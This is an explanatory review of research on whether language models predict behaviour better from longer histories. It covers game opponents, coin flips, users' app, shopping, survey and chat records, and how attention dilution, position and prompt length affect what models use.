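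The estimator's perfect score at 100 rounds is surprising. A 50/25/25 player makes about 50 moves other than rock in 100 rounds. If at least 59% of those are paper, the record fits the 50/33/17 strategy better, and this happens by chance about 11% of the time. Perhaps the records followed the stated mixes more closely than independent draws would. At 1,000 rounds, the same mix-up should happen less than once in 10,000 games, so a perfect score is expected. The models' accuracy fell as the records got longer, although an ideal reader's accuracy should rise.

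Miscounting could explain why accuracy falls for fixed-frequency players, but only if it gets worse as the record grows. If a model missed the same share of each type of move whatever the record's length, its proportions would be equally wrong after 100 rounds and after 1,000, so its accuracy would not drop. The growing total variation distances in the weaker models suggest that their counts did get worse.

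### Rules that reach further back

In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the opponent and the list of candidates. A single random process produced a string of As, Bs and Cs, where each symbol's probabilities depended on the previous one, two, four or eight symbols. The models saw 256 or 2,048 symbols and had to continue the string. The main measure was how much more likely the continuation was under the true rule than under the overall symbol frequencies.

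When the rule depended on the previous four symbols or fewer, the models' continuations often showed a gain. At eight symbols, the gain collapsed for most models. Giving the models 2,048 symbols instead of 256 did not reliably help.

The comparison method was a simple counter given only the same string as the models. It recorded what had followed each sequence of symbols and fell back on shorter sequences for those it had not seen before. At eight symbols, it came closer to the true transition probabilities than any of the language models did, although it can't have learned the whole rule, because there are 6,561 possible sequences of eight symbols and the longest string had only 2,048 symbols.

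Missing evidence can't fully explain the models' failure, because in another version of the test, including the complete table of transition probabilities in the prompt did not reliably improve the continuations either. The models had trouble following the rule even when they didn't need to infer it.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

To separate inferring a rule from applying it, Wang and colleagues had four configurations read 1,000 rounds, name the players and write the next 1,000. An early mistake in the continuation changes which later moves are correct, so the team added a test with teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the true history and predicts only the next move.

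| Correct next moves (%) | DeepSeek Reasoner | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 93.3 | 82.5 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Cases with the player correctly named | 97.2 | 89.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 |

Under the reactive rules in this experiment, the opponent's last move fully determines the answer. Even so, the two weaker configurations got about a third of the moves wrong after naming the right player. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 had much less trouble applying the rule once, and some of their errors in the long continuations came from failing to keep applying it.

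A similar gap appears in a film-rating task from *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw up to 50 ratings by a user who belonged to one of four described types, and had to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at inferring the type, but this did not reliably improve their rating predictions.

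In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained linear probes, which are simple regressions, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activations. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked.

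This doesn't prove that the models had worked out the strategy internally, because a regression trained only on the visible record was nearly as accurate as the probe on this task, which mostly requires counting. For the game's equilibrium and the opponent's hidden type, the same regression stayed near chance while the probes did better, so in those cases the activations contained something the models had computed.

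The evidence that the models used their information badly is stronger. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, so the models could not write out any reasoning. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between estimates and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

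Sobotka and colleagues also measured how the internal estimates changed from round to round. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. Each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 2.25, no matter the round. Llama's estimates moved by about the right amount in the early rounds and by too little later on. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and ideal updates had fallen below half its starting value. Updates that are too small but in the right direction would make error fall too slowly, but they would not make it rise.

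Models can fail to execute a strategy even when they don't have to infer it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one letter with a stated probability between 1% and 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. None of them reliably produced the stated frequencies without a random-number tool, even when they were shown a list of their own earlier choices. Access to the tool brought the frequencies much closer to the stated ones.

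A model that simulates a player move by move could therefore reproduce the player's habits inaccurately even after inferring them perfectly. Researchers who want a forecast can avoid simulation by asking the model for probabilities or reading them from its output.

### Coin flips and hidden states

In other experiments, models did learn from longer records. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, sequences of flips from a biased coin and read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from each model. All the models initially favoured heads, but their forecasts moved towards the coin's true bias as the prompt included more flips. Three flips made a large difference, although the forecasts still differed from the true bias after 100. Stating the bias in words had little effect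 on the base models.

Samanta and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 flips and compared the models with the ideal Bayesian forecast, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The smallest models stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the coins better but often gave forecasts near 0 or 1 when the ideal was much more moderate. On a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, such overconfidence is worse than ignoring the record. A forecast of 0.95 has an average log loss of 1.14 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess.

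The wording of the task may explain some of this overconfidence. The models had to "Predict the next flip", and the best single prediction for such a coin is always heads. A model trained to give correct answers might therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it had estimated the bias well. Gupta and colleagues' prompts instead left a sentence about the flips for the model to complete, which a model is less likely to treat as a request for the best single prediction.

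*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for long histories. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random over time and determines the probabilities of what an observer sees. An example is a player who drifts between cautious and bold play. The researchers built 234 such processes and gave open Qwen and Llama models between 4 and 2,048 observations.

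Accuracy generally rose with the length of the record and then levelled off. When the process was fairly regular and its past states soon stopped mattering, the final accuracy was close to that of an algorithm that had the true parameters. In the examples reported, the models' full probability forecasts also approached the correct ones, so the models improved at more than picking the likeliest symbol. More random or slower-changing processes were harder for both the models and the algorithm.

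Dai and colleagues then used records of animals' choices. In a task where mice turned a wheel towards a visual stimulus, the language model predicted 86.2% of choices once it had more than 1,000 trials of context, compared with an average of 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. In a second task, rats had to track drifting reward probabilities. The language model's accuracy on this task improved only marginally with more history and stayed well below that of a specialised model.

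These models were smaller and older than GPT-5, yet they benefited from records twice as long as the longest rock-paper-scissors games. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Dai and colleagues gave the models a bare sequence and measured the probabilities they assigned to the next symbol, which is close to what language models do in training. Wang and colleagues asked for a written answer that required counting and comparing 19 candidates. Measuring next-move probabilities on the rock-paper-scissors records would show whether the models had learned more from them than their written answers showed.

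*Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) falls between these results. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 reasoned in writing and predicted the next action of trained software agents, such as one that rocks a car back and forth to get it up a hill. A longer history generally improved accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off, and Llama 3 70B sometimes got worse. Without a statistical estimator for comparison, it is unclear how much the extra history could have improved the predictions. All three models are also now far from the state of the art.

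### Recency bias

A model can make poor use of a long record by giving too much weight to the latest events. Gupta and colleagues measured this with a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. For each model, they fitted a discount factor that multiplied the weight of all earlier flips after every new flip. A factor of 1 would count all flips equally. The best fit was 0.88 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 0.47 for its post-trained version. The post-trained version also had a lower factor than the base model for Gemma 2 2B, but a higher one for Mistral 7B.

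Some discounting made sense here because the coin had changed. After 100 flips, an equal-weight count would give about a 50% chance of heads, when the true chance was 25%. But a factor of 0.47 gives more than half the total weight to the last flip. If a model kept using that factor on a steady 75% coin, its forecasts would typically be off by about 26 percentage points, no matter how long the history was.

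*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports a more extreme case in models' own choices. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after every choice. In one task, option A paid 6 or nothing and option B paid 9 or nothing. Exactly one of them paid in each round, with equal chances, so B was better on average.

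When the history came as an ordinary chat, both models picked the previous round's winner in 100% of trials, so they chose B only about half the time and did not benefit from the growing record. Human participants picked the previous winner in 58% of trials and chose B in 65%. Restating the full record in every prompt raised Gemini's share of B choices from 50% to 61%, but GPT-4o mini's only from 51% to 53%.

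Recency bias alone makes a history curve flat, as in the earlier example of a model that uses only the last choice. It can't explain why GPT-5-mini's accuracy on fixed-frequency players fell from 72% to 30%, because the last 100 rounds of a long game are as informative as a 100-round game. The earlier 900 rounds must have interfered with the model's use of the last 100.

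## Predicting people from their past behaviour

Researchers can't calculate the Bayes risk for real people's choices, but they can vary how much of a person's record a model sees and check whether its predictions improve. They have done this for app use, shopping, schoolwork, bets, survey answers and private messages. A longer record often makes little difference, sometimes keeps improving predictions, and rarely makes them clearly worse.

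Hardly any of this work plots cross-entropy against history length. Studies that score predictions of human choices by cross-entropy tend to report one average over all trials, as Namazova and colleagues did. A model that improved for 50 trials and then got worse could have the same average as one that improved throughout. The published curves mostly show accuracy, word overlap or AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case in which the person did something higher than a random case in which they didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

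None of these measures would reveal growing overconfidence, and language models sometimes have a higher cross-entropy on human choices than random guessing. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), LLaMA, an early open model, had a total loss of 6,307.9 nats on a task with two options, or 1.06 bits per choice. Random guessing had a loss of 5,977.7 nats, or 1 bit per choice.

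### App use, shopping and schoolwork

Kuaishou is a Chinese app where people watch short videos and live streams, see adverts and shop. For *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity from 200 of its users and gave eleven models 6,000 prediction tasks. In a typical task, the model receives a list of what the user watched, for how long and how they reacted, along with a description of a new video, and predicts whether the user will like it.

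A user's history contains information that helps predict their actions. Qwen3-235B had an AUC of 0.67 with the user's own history in the prompt, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history. Its F1 score was 0.26 with the user's own history and 0.12 without it. F1 combines the share of predicted actions that happened with the share of actual actions that the model predicted.

Adding more of the same record helped much less. For 66 users with histories longer than 128,000 tokens, Chen and colleagues varied the window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and found no consistent improvement, except in Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept improving.

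In one example, a user was becoming interested in buying a phone accessory. At 48,000 tokens, the prompt covered five days in which the user glanced at accessories without opening a product page. At 96,000, it also included searches for the phone, comparison videos and 24 minutes in a related live stream. At 128,000, it also included a question from the user about which accessories were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted wrongly at 48,000 and 64,000 tokens and correctly at 96,000 and 128,000. GPT-5.2 was right at all four lengths. Qwen3-235B was right only at 96,000, even though the history added at 128,000 supported the right answer. Over many such cases, average accuracy could stay flat while some predictions changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

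*Less is More* (Chauhan, 2026) tested how well four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, could predict a customer's next office product from the last 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 they had bought. The 50 customers and the purchases to be predicted were the same at every history length. Word overlap with the actual product made up 70% of the score, and naming the right category made up 30%. The average scores across the models were 0.19, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, respectively. No model's score changed significantly between 5 and 50 products.

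The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The standard deviation of scores across customers was about 0.1. If a customer's scores at two history lengths were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference for one model would be about 0.04, or a fifth of the typical score. The experiment also had no condition without purchases, so it can't show whether even the first five helped.

*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models could predict if a student would get the next question right. It used the records of 500 students on ASSISTments, an American platform for maths practice, including the full text of each question, the student's answer and any hints they asked for. The models' AUC stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6 whether the student had answered 50 earlier questions or 400. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 56.2%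 of the time, compared with 51.3% for always predicting a correct answer.

The choice of test questions explains part of this result. The test set included the first question each student got right and the first one they got wrong in each block of ten, which made the students look more alike. If answers are independent, about 61% of the test answers are right for a student who gets 90% of all questions right, compared with about 50% for a student who gets 60% right. General ability is probably the easiest thing to learn from a long record, and this sampling removed most of its value for prediction.

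The points on the curve also cover different questions. Each prediction used the student's whole record up to that point, and students answered between 211 and 421 questions, so only those with long records could contribute to the point at 400 questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a longer record affects predictions for a given question.

The same study shows that rising accuracy can also be misleading. When Llama 3.3 70B predicted the student's exact answer, its accuracy rose from 37% to 48% with longer histories. However, it usually gave the correct answer to the question. When the student had written something else, it predicted the student's answer only 3.7% of the time.

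### Bets, survey answers and messages

Longer records helped more on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares in the outcomes of future events. In *BehaviorBench*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the trades of 2,000 accounts from public records. In one task, models predicted which outcome an account would end up backing in a market. In the other, they predicted the size of its next trade and whether it would be a purchase or a sale.

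Yang and colleagues varied the length of the history for 100 of the accounts. Accuracy on the final position was much higher with a modest amount of history than with none. Accuracy on the next trade rose more steadily and was highest with the full visible record. The error in predicted trade size followed a similar pattern.

Yang and colleagues did find that very long histories eventually made one estimate worse when models worked from a written profile of the account. The estimate was how much of the account's final position would be in its main outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this "confidence", but it describes the trader's holdings, so the result isn't evidence that the models' own probabilities became overconfident.

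Accounts that had traded in more markets were harder to predict, but not necessarily because their histories were longer. The comparison is between different traders, and someone who bets on 300 markets may be less consistent than someone who bets on 30. Some accounts may also be automated. A long record could help a model predict a trading program that follows a fixed rule in a way that it wouldn't help predict a person.

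Surveys allow a similar test with known individuals. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) hid some of each respondent's answers in two surveys and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small to fill them in. One survey had 500 respondents and 22 questions about automated cars, and the other had 426 respondents and 21 questions about light electric vehicles. They compared the models' answers with the real ones using a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses.

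All three models predicted better on both surveys when they saw about half of a person's answers (11) than when they saw about a fifth (4). Seeing four fifths helped further, but that gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the electric-vehicle survey. The questions left to predict changed as more answers became visible, but each respondent had a random question order, so this shouldn't favour any one condition.

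A simple rule that chose the answer closest in meaning to one the person had already given also did better on the car survey when the share of known answers rose from a fifth to a half. More known answers make it more likely that one of them is to a question much like the hidden one. That may be why longer histories improve predictions of survey answers more reliably than predictions of purchases. Survey questions cover the same few attitudes repeatedly, while someone's fiftieth most recent stationery purchase may have little to do with their next one.

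Models that imitate a person's writing have also improved with more history. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that predicted comments kept getting closer to the real ones as the prompt grew from 0 to 29 earlier comments. Part of the early gain came from learning the format, since a model without extra training wrote comments more than four times as long as the real ones when it had no examples.

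In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ten years of one volunteer's private messages and let it retrieve five relevant memories for each question. As they extended the history from the most recent year to the most recent eight, the model's replies shared more words with the volunteer's own. Beyond about eight years, this overlap levelled off and dipped slightly. The model always received five memories, so the gain came from having more messages to choose from, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of a longer prompt. It also covers only one person and 60 questions.

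An interview can replace a log of behaviour. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues used interviews with about 1,000 Americans to predict their individual choices. An interviewer can ask about parts of someone's life that a shopping or viewing history doesn't cover, so a longer interview may keep adding new information after a log has become mostly repetitive.

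### Preferences and promises in conversation

AI assistants can also learn about people from what they said in earlier chats. The main tests of this use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers know exactly.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 756 chat histories in which preferences depend on the situation. In one, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. Models read eight earlier sessions and had to infer which preference applied to a new request. In a third of the histories the user had changed their mind, and in another third they held the opposite preference in a different situation.

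None of the ten models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall, so at least half of what each model inferred was wrong or irrelevant, and each missed at least 35% of what the user wanted. The models had trouble working out which earlier sessions were relevant. Length was probably not the main obstacle, because the histories averaged only about 8,200 tokens.

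*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer histories, from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens, on models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Performance dropped significantly as the histories got longer. However, the researchers lengthened them by adding conversations that contained nothing about the user. This shows that models can lose track of a preference among irrelevant text, but it doesn't show that learning more about a user makes predictions worse.

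A further problem with real people is that they don't always do what they say. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 Chinese students each played a six-round game with each of five AI agents. In every round, the two players could chat before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got nothing, and someone who defected against a cooperator got 3.

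Eight open-weight models then predicted the students' choices. Their AUC was 0.80 with the record of earlier decisions, 0.70 with the conversations and 0.79 with both. Adding the conversations to the record had large effects that cancelled out. In rounds where a student announced a decision, adding that round's conversation raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 74%, because accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when students kept their word but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

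The models were right to give some weight to what students said, but they gave it too much. When a student announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the models gave that choice an average probability of 0.13 without the conversation and 0.69 with it. Students made the announced choice in 40% of these rounds.

### Why more history often makes little difference

People predicted behaviour on Kuaishou better than the models did. Three annotators, who could search up to 32,000 tokens of history for each task, scored 56.1 overall, compared with 44.6 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5. On yes-or-no predictions about videos, the annotators' F1 score was 50.2% and the model's was 33.1%. The annotators did only a sample of the tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. Some behaviour may be too random to predict from any record, but randomness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.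 These results don't show that activity from before those 32,000 tokens would have helped.

Part of the gap comes from models predicting too much activity. Users took the action in only about 9% of the video cases. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of about 16%, and Qwen3-235B scored 18.3%. But its AUC of 0.67 shows it could partly distinguish likely actions from unlikely ones. If a model says "yes" far too often, a longer history could improve its ranking of cases without changing its F1 score much. Some F1 curves may therefore stay flat even though AUC or cross-entropy would show an improvement.

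Another possibility is that recent history already contains nearly everything useful. Chen and colleagues argue against this. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to trace 180 purchases and similar events back through users' logs, then checked the results by hand. More than 60% of the trails went back more than three days. But a plausible trail is easy to find once you know that someone bought something. The same user may have left many similar trails that led to no purchase, and only a comparison with those would show whether the older clues improve predictions.

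The gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 are better evidence that the older activity contained something useful, because they came from the same users whose longer histories didn't consistently help the other models. The other models may have failed to use it, as Qwen3-235B did in the phone example, or may have needed less of it, as GPT-5.2 did when it predicted correctly from the most recent five days.

Changing tastes would also make old records less useful. On average, only about 37% of the interest categories that a Kuaishou user engaged with across two consecutive days appeared on both days. Interests may change quickly, or people with stable interests may look at different things each day. In either case, adding old records would not raise an ideal predictor's error. The slight dip after eight years in the messaging experiment may be because outdated messages displaced more recent ones among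 the five memories.

*MLLMRec-R1* (2026) compares film recommenders based on language models with conventional models that process sequences of choices. The language models did best with the last ten films and worse with twenty, while the conventional models did about equally well with both. The conventional models' results suggest that the older films added little. The drop for language models is harder to interpret, because the twenty-film test excluded users with shorter records, which left less data for training.

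None of these experiments included the strongest models of December 2026. Newer models may already do better if the problem is mainly that models fail to use the record, but better models won't help if the older records contain little useful information.

### Retrieving and summarising the record

Models that struggle to use a long record may do better with a selection or summary of it. Chen and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-235B. For the selection, they retrieved the 100 interactions from the full history that were most similar to the new situation. For the summary, a smaller model condensed each 4,000 tokens of activity into at most 1,000. The table gives F1 scores for yes-or-no predictions.

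| F1 score (%) | Video | Live streams | Adverts | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent history | 18.3 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Retrieved interactions | 17.9 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| Summaries | 20.7 | 31.1 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 24.3 |

Chen and colleagues say that retrieval and summaries both brought modest gains, but retrieval lowered the average. Retrieving interactions by similarity can miss useful clues, such as a search for a phone when the question is about a phone case, and it also loses the order of the interactions. Summaries helped in all four areas, though more than half of the total gain came from live streams. They drew on the whole history, while the baseline used only the most recent part, so the gain suggests that older activity was useful once condensed.

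Whether a summary helps also depends on what the model has to predict. Yang and colleagues replaced an account's raw trading history with a short profile of its interests and habits. Ten of eleven models predicted the final position better from the profile than from recent raw history. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.2%, and its error on the size of the main holding fell from 0.30 to 0.18. A random account's profile led to worse predictions than no profile, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more text.

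Eight of the eleven models predicted the next trade better from raw history than from a profile. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 75.4% with the raw history to 69.1% with the profile. A profile might record that an account usually sticks with its first position, but the next trade may depend on what the account did an hour ago.

Retrieval worked better for personal messages. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked replies by how likely they were to be genuine. They ranked the fine-tuned model with retrieval above the fine-tuned model alone in 61% of direct comparisons, though they still picked the volunteer's real replies most often. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly captured the volunteer's style, while retrieval helped with opinions and preferences.

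Selecting records in advance can also throw away useful ones. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system trained to weigh a user's entire history. On both tasks tested, it did best with all the records and worse when a keyword search first cut them to between 10 and 50.

In the cooperation games, Zhang and colleagues improved predictions by giving the models a list of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round. When a student announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the list lowered the models' average estimate that they would follow through from 0.69 to 0.40, which matched how often students kept their word. Adding the earlier conversations lowered the estimate only to 0.60, because they contained the promises but not what happened afterwards.

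Zhang and colleagues didn't report cross-entropy, but these averages give a rough idea of it. If every forecast had equalled the average, the loss would have been 1.23 bits with only the current round's conversation, 1.09 bits with the earlier conversations added and 0.97 bits with the list. Only the list would have beaten a coin toss, which has a loss of 1 bit. There were only 53 such rounds, from 20 students, so the exact match with their behaviour may be partly luck.

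## How length, position and irrelevant text affect what a model uses

A longer interaction history has several effects at once, and any of them could make a model's predictions worse. It adds items that compete for the model's attention and text that only looks relevant, moves the instructions further from the question, and gives the model more to copy. Researchers have tried to separate these effects, mostly using factual questions rather than predictions of behaviour.

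### How attention divides its weight

Most current language models are transformers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt through a mechanism called attention. Each layer contains many attention heads. To help predict the next token, a head gives every earlier token a score s, which measures how well two lists of numbers match, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

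wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head outputs a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

If one item in a record matters for a prediction and scores 3 points higher than every other item, it gets as much weight as 20 of the others, since exp(3) is about 20. With 10 other items, it gets 20/(20 + 10) of the total weight, or about 67%, but with 1,000 it gets only about 2%. If the other items resemble it more closely, the gap in scores is smaller, so fewer of them are enough to reduce its share to the same level.

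| Relevant item's share of the weight | 10 other items | 100 other items | 1,000 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 8 points higher | 99.7% | 96.8% | 74.9% |
| Scores 3 points higher | 66.8% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Scores 1 point higher | 21.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Attention dilution is the drop in the average share of attention each token gets as a text grows longer. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which all attention scores come from the same distribution. A 100-token instruction then gets an average of 10% of the attention weight in a 1,000-token text and 1% in a 10,000-token text. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes dilution from a second failure, in which a single misleading item scores higher than the relevant one. Adding items makes both failures more likely.

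Dilution is a problem when a forecast depends on one item, such as a user's question about which phone accessories are compatible. It doesn't necessarily matter when every item is evidence. For example, an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 choices computes the proportion of As, which is what is needed to estimate a steady preference.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution inside a model. They trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code of the document that answered a question. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 (about a million tokens). In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Some attention heads still scored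 the right document highest more often than the model output its code, so the model sometimes failed to name a document that those heads had found.

This alone shows only a correlation between attention and accuracy, so Gollapudi and colleagues changed the attention calculation. They multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, N. In the simplest case, this turns an advantage of exp(g) into N^g, which grows at least as fast as the number of competitors if the gap g is at least 1. They also let some layers attend to only a selection of the documents. The changes raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%, which is good evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse.

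The model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, though, so it may have been unusually vulnerable. The task also got harder. Even a conventional search model, which scores each document separately and so isn't affected by dilution, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%.

Models also give attention to tokens that carry little information, such as the first few in the prompt. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample. A modified training method raised this to 41.4%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing a fixed share of attention this way does more harm in a longer prompt, because the remaining attention has to cover more text.

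### Text that looks relevant

If dilution matters, text that resembles the answer should harm a model's performance much more than unrelated text does. Gao, Chen and Huang tested this in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), using prompts of fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer to a question. The rest was either unrelated filler (one sentence about grass and sky repeated many times, or random Wikipedia passages) or passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer.

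Accuracy fell most steeply when these near-relevant passages replaced the first 10% of the filler. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, that first 10% accounted for 58% of the total drop in accuracy. The pattern also appeared in the larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

Measurements in Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. In the attention heads that retrieve information, the right passage scored 7 to 10 points higher than the repeated sentence but only 2 to 3 points higher than the near-relevant passages. On average, one near-relevant token received as much attention as 340 tokens of the repeated sentence. If near-relevant passages made up 10% of the filler, they would receive about 97% of the attention given to wrong passages, and adding more beyond that made less difference.

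The measured scores match the pattern in accuracy. Dividing them all by 0.9 should have sharpened the model's focus on the right passage, but it lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted in training to the usual calculation.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by dilution. They shortened two prompts of 131,000 tokens, one by removing the near-relevant passages that made up 80% of it, and the other by removing random passages that made up the same share. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by about the same amount in both, even though the second prompt kept all 26,000 tokens of its near-relevant text. If random passages compete for attention as weakly as the repeated sentence, removing them should have freed very little of it, so shortening the prompt must have helped in some other way, as it did in the RULER tests by Shi and colleagues. Removing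 near-relevant text was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none of it was left.

A person's record is mostly near-relevant text. Old purchases and videos resemble the one the model must predict, whether or not they help predict it. These results suggest that removing half of the unhelpful entries may do little except shorten the prompt.

### Position

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) moved the relevant text and kept everything else the same. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

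GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, with no passages, and 88.3% when it saw only the passage containing the answer. When it saw 20 or 30 passages and that passage was in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory. For a given number of passages, only their order changed, so position caused the differences in accuracy.

Even in 2023, not every model behaved this way. Claude 1.3 could look up a random code in a list of 300 almost perfectly, wherever the code was. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the prompt. A long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as low as 45.6% on the lists of 300 codes, but reached 100% when the request came both before and after the list. Repeating the request made little difference on the task with Wikipedia passages.

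Later tests found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) reports that, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with facts near the end. In long prompts, they often found a fact more easily in the middle than at the start. *Context Rot* (July 2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber for the software company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found no notable difference in accuracy across 11 positions for a sentence hidden in a long text.

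*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes from earlier research that position effects depend on the model, the prompt length and the task. They can be marginal in practical retrieval, where they affect relevant and misleading passages alike. None of these tests included the strongest models of December 2026, so the U-shaped curve may not apply to those models.

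Researchers have proposed several reasons why models use the middle of a prompt poorly. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), RoPE, a common method of encoding position, gives more weight to nearby tokens. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted the part of attention that depended only on position. The models then used the middle of the prompt much better, so this positional bias was a cause of the problem in those models.

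For a record in time order, favouring the end does harm mainly when the useful evidence is old.

### Length when the relevant text is easy to find

A model might fail on a long prompt even when it can find the information it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested this by inserting up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. With prompts of that length, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word when asked, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. The recitation was a separate request, so the model may have found the facts less reliably while solving the problems.

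When researchers put the facts right before the question, with only blank space ahead of both, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. Distance between the facts and the question therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also hid the filler from the model's attention, so that it couldn't draw attention away from the relevant text. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47%, so this dilution of attention can't fully explain the loss either.

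These experiments show that the added tokens caused the errors, but they don't show that length itself did. Blank space and hidden tokens are unusual inputs, and in Liu's 2026 retrieval test, hidden text did a lot of harm while ordinary visible prose did almost none. Essays are more natural filler, but they can distract the model.

Stronger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 1 point on exam questions and 7 on school maths, where Gemini gained 6. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how much, if anything, the best models of December 2026 lose. More recently, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept improving up to 128,000 tokens of app history, as the previous section showed, which suggests that decline isn't inevitable.

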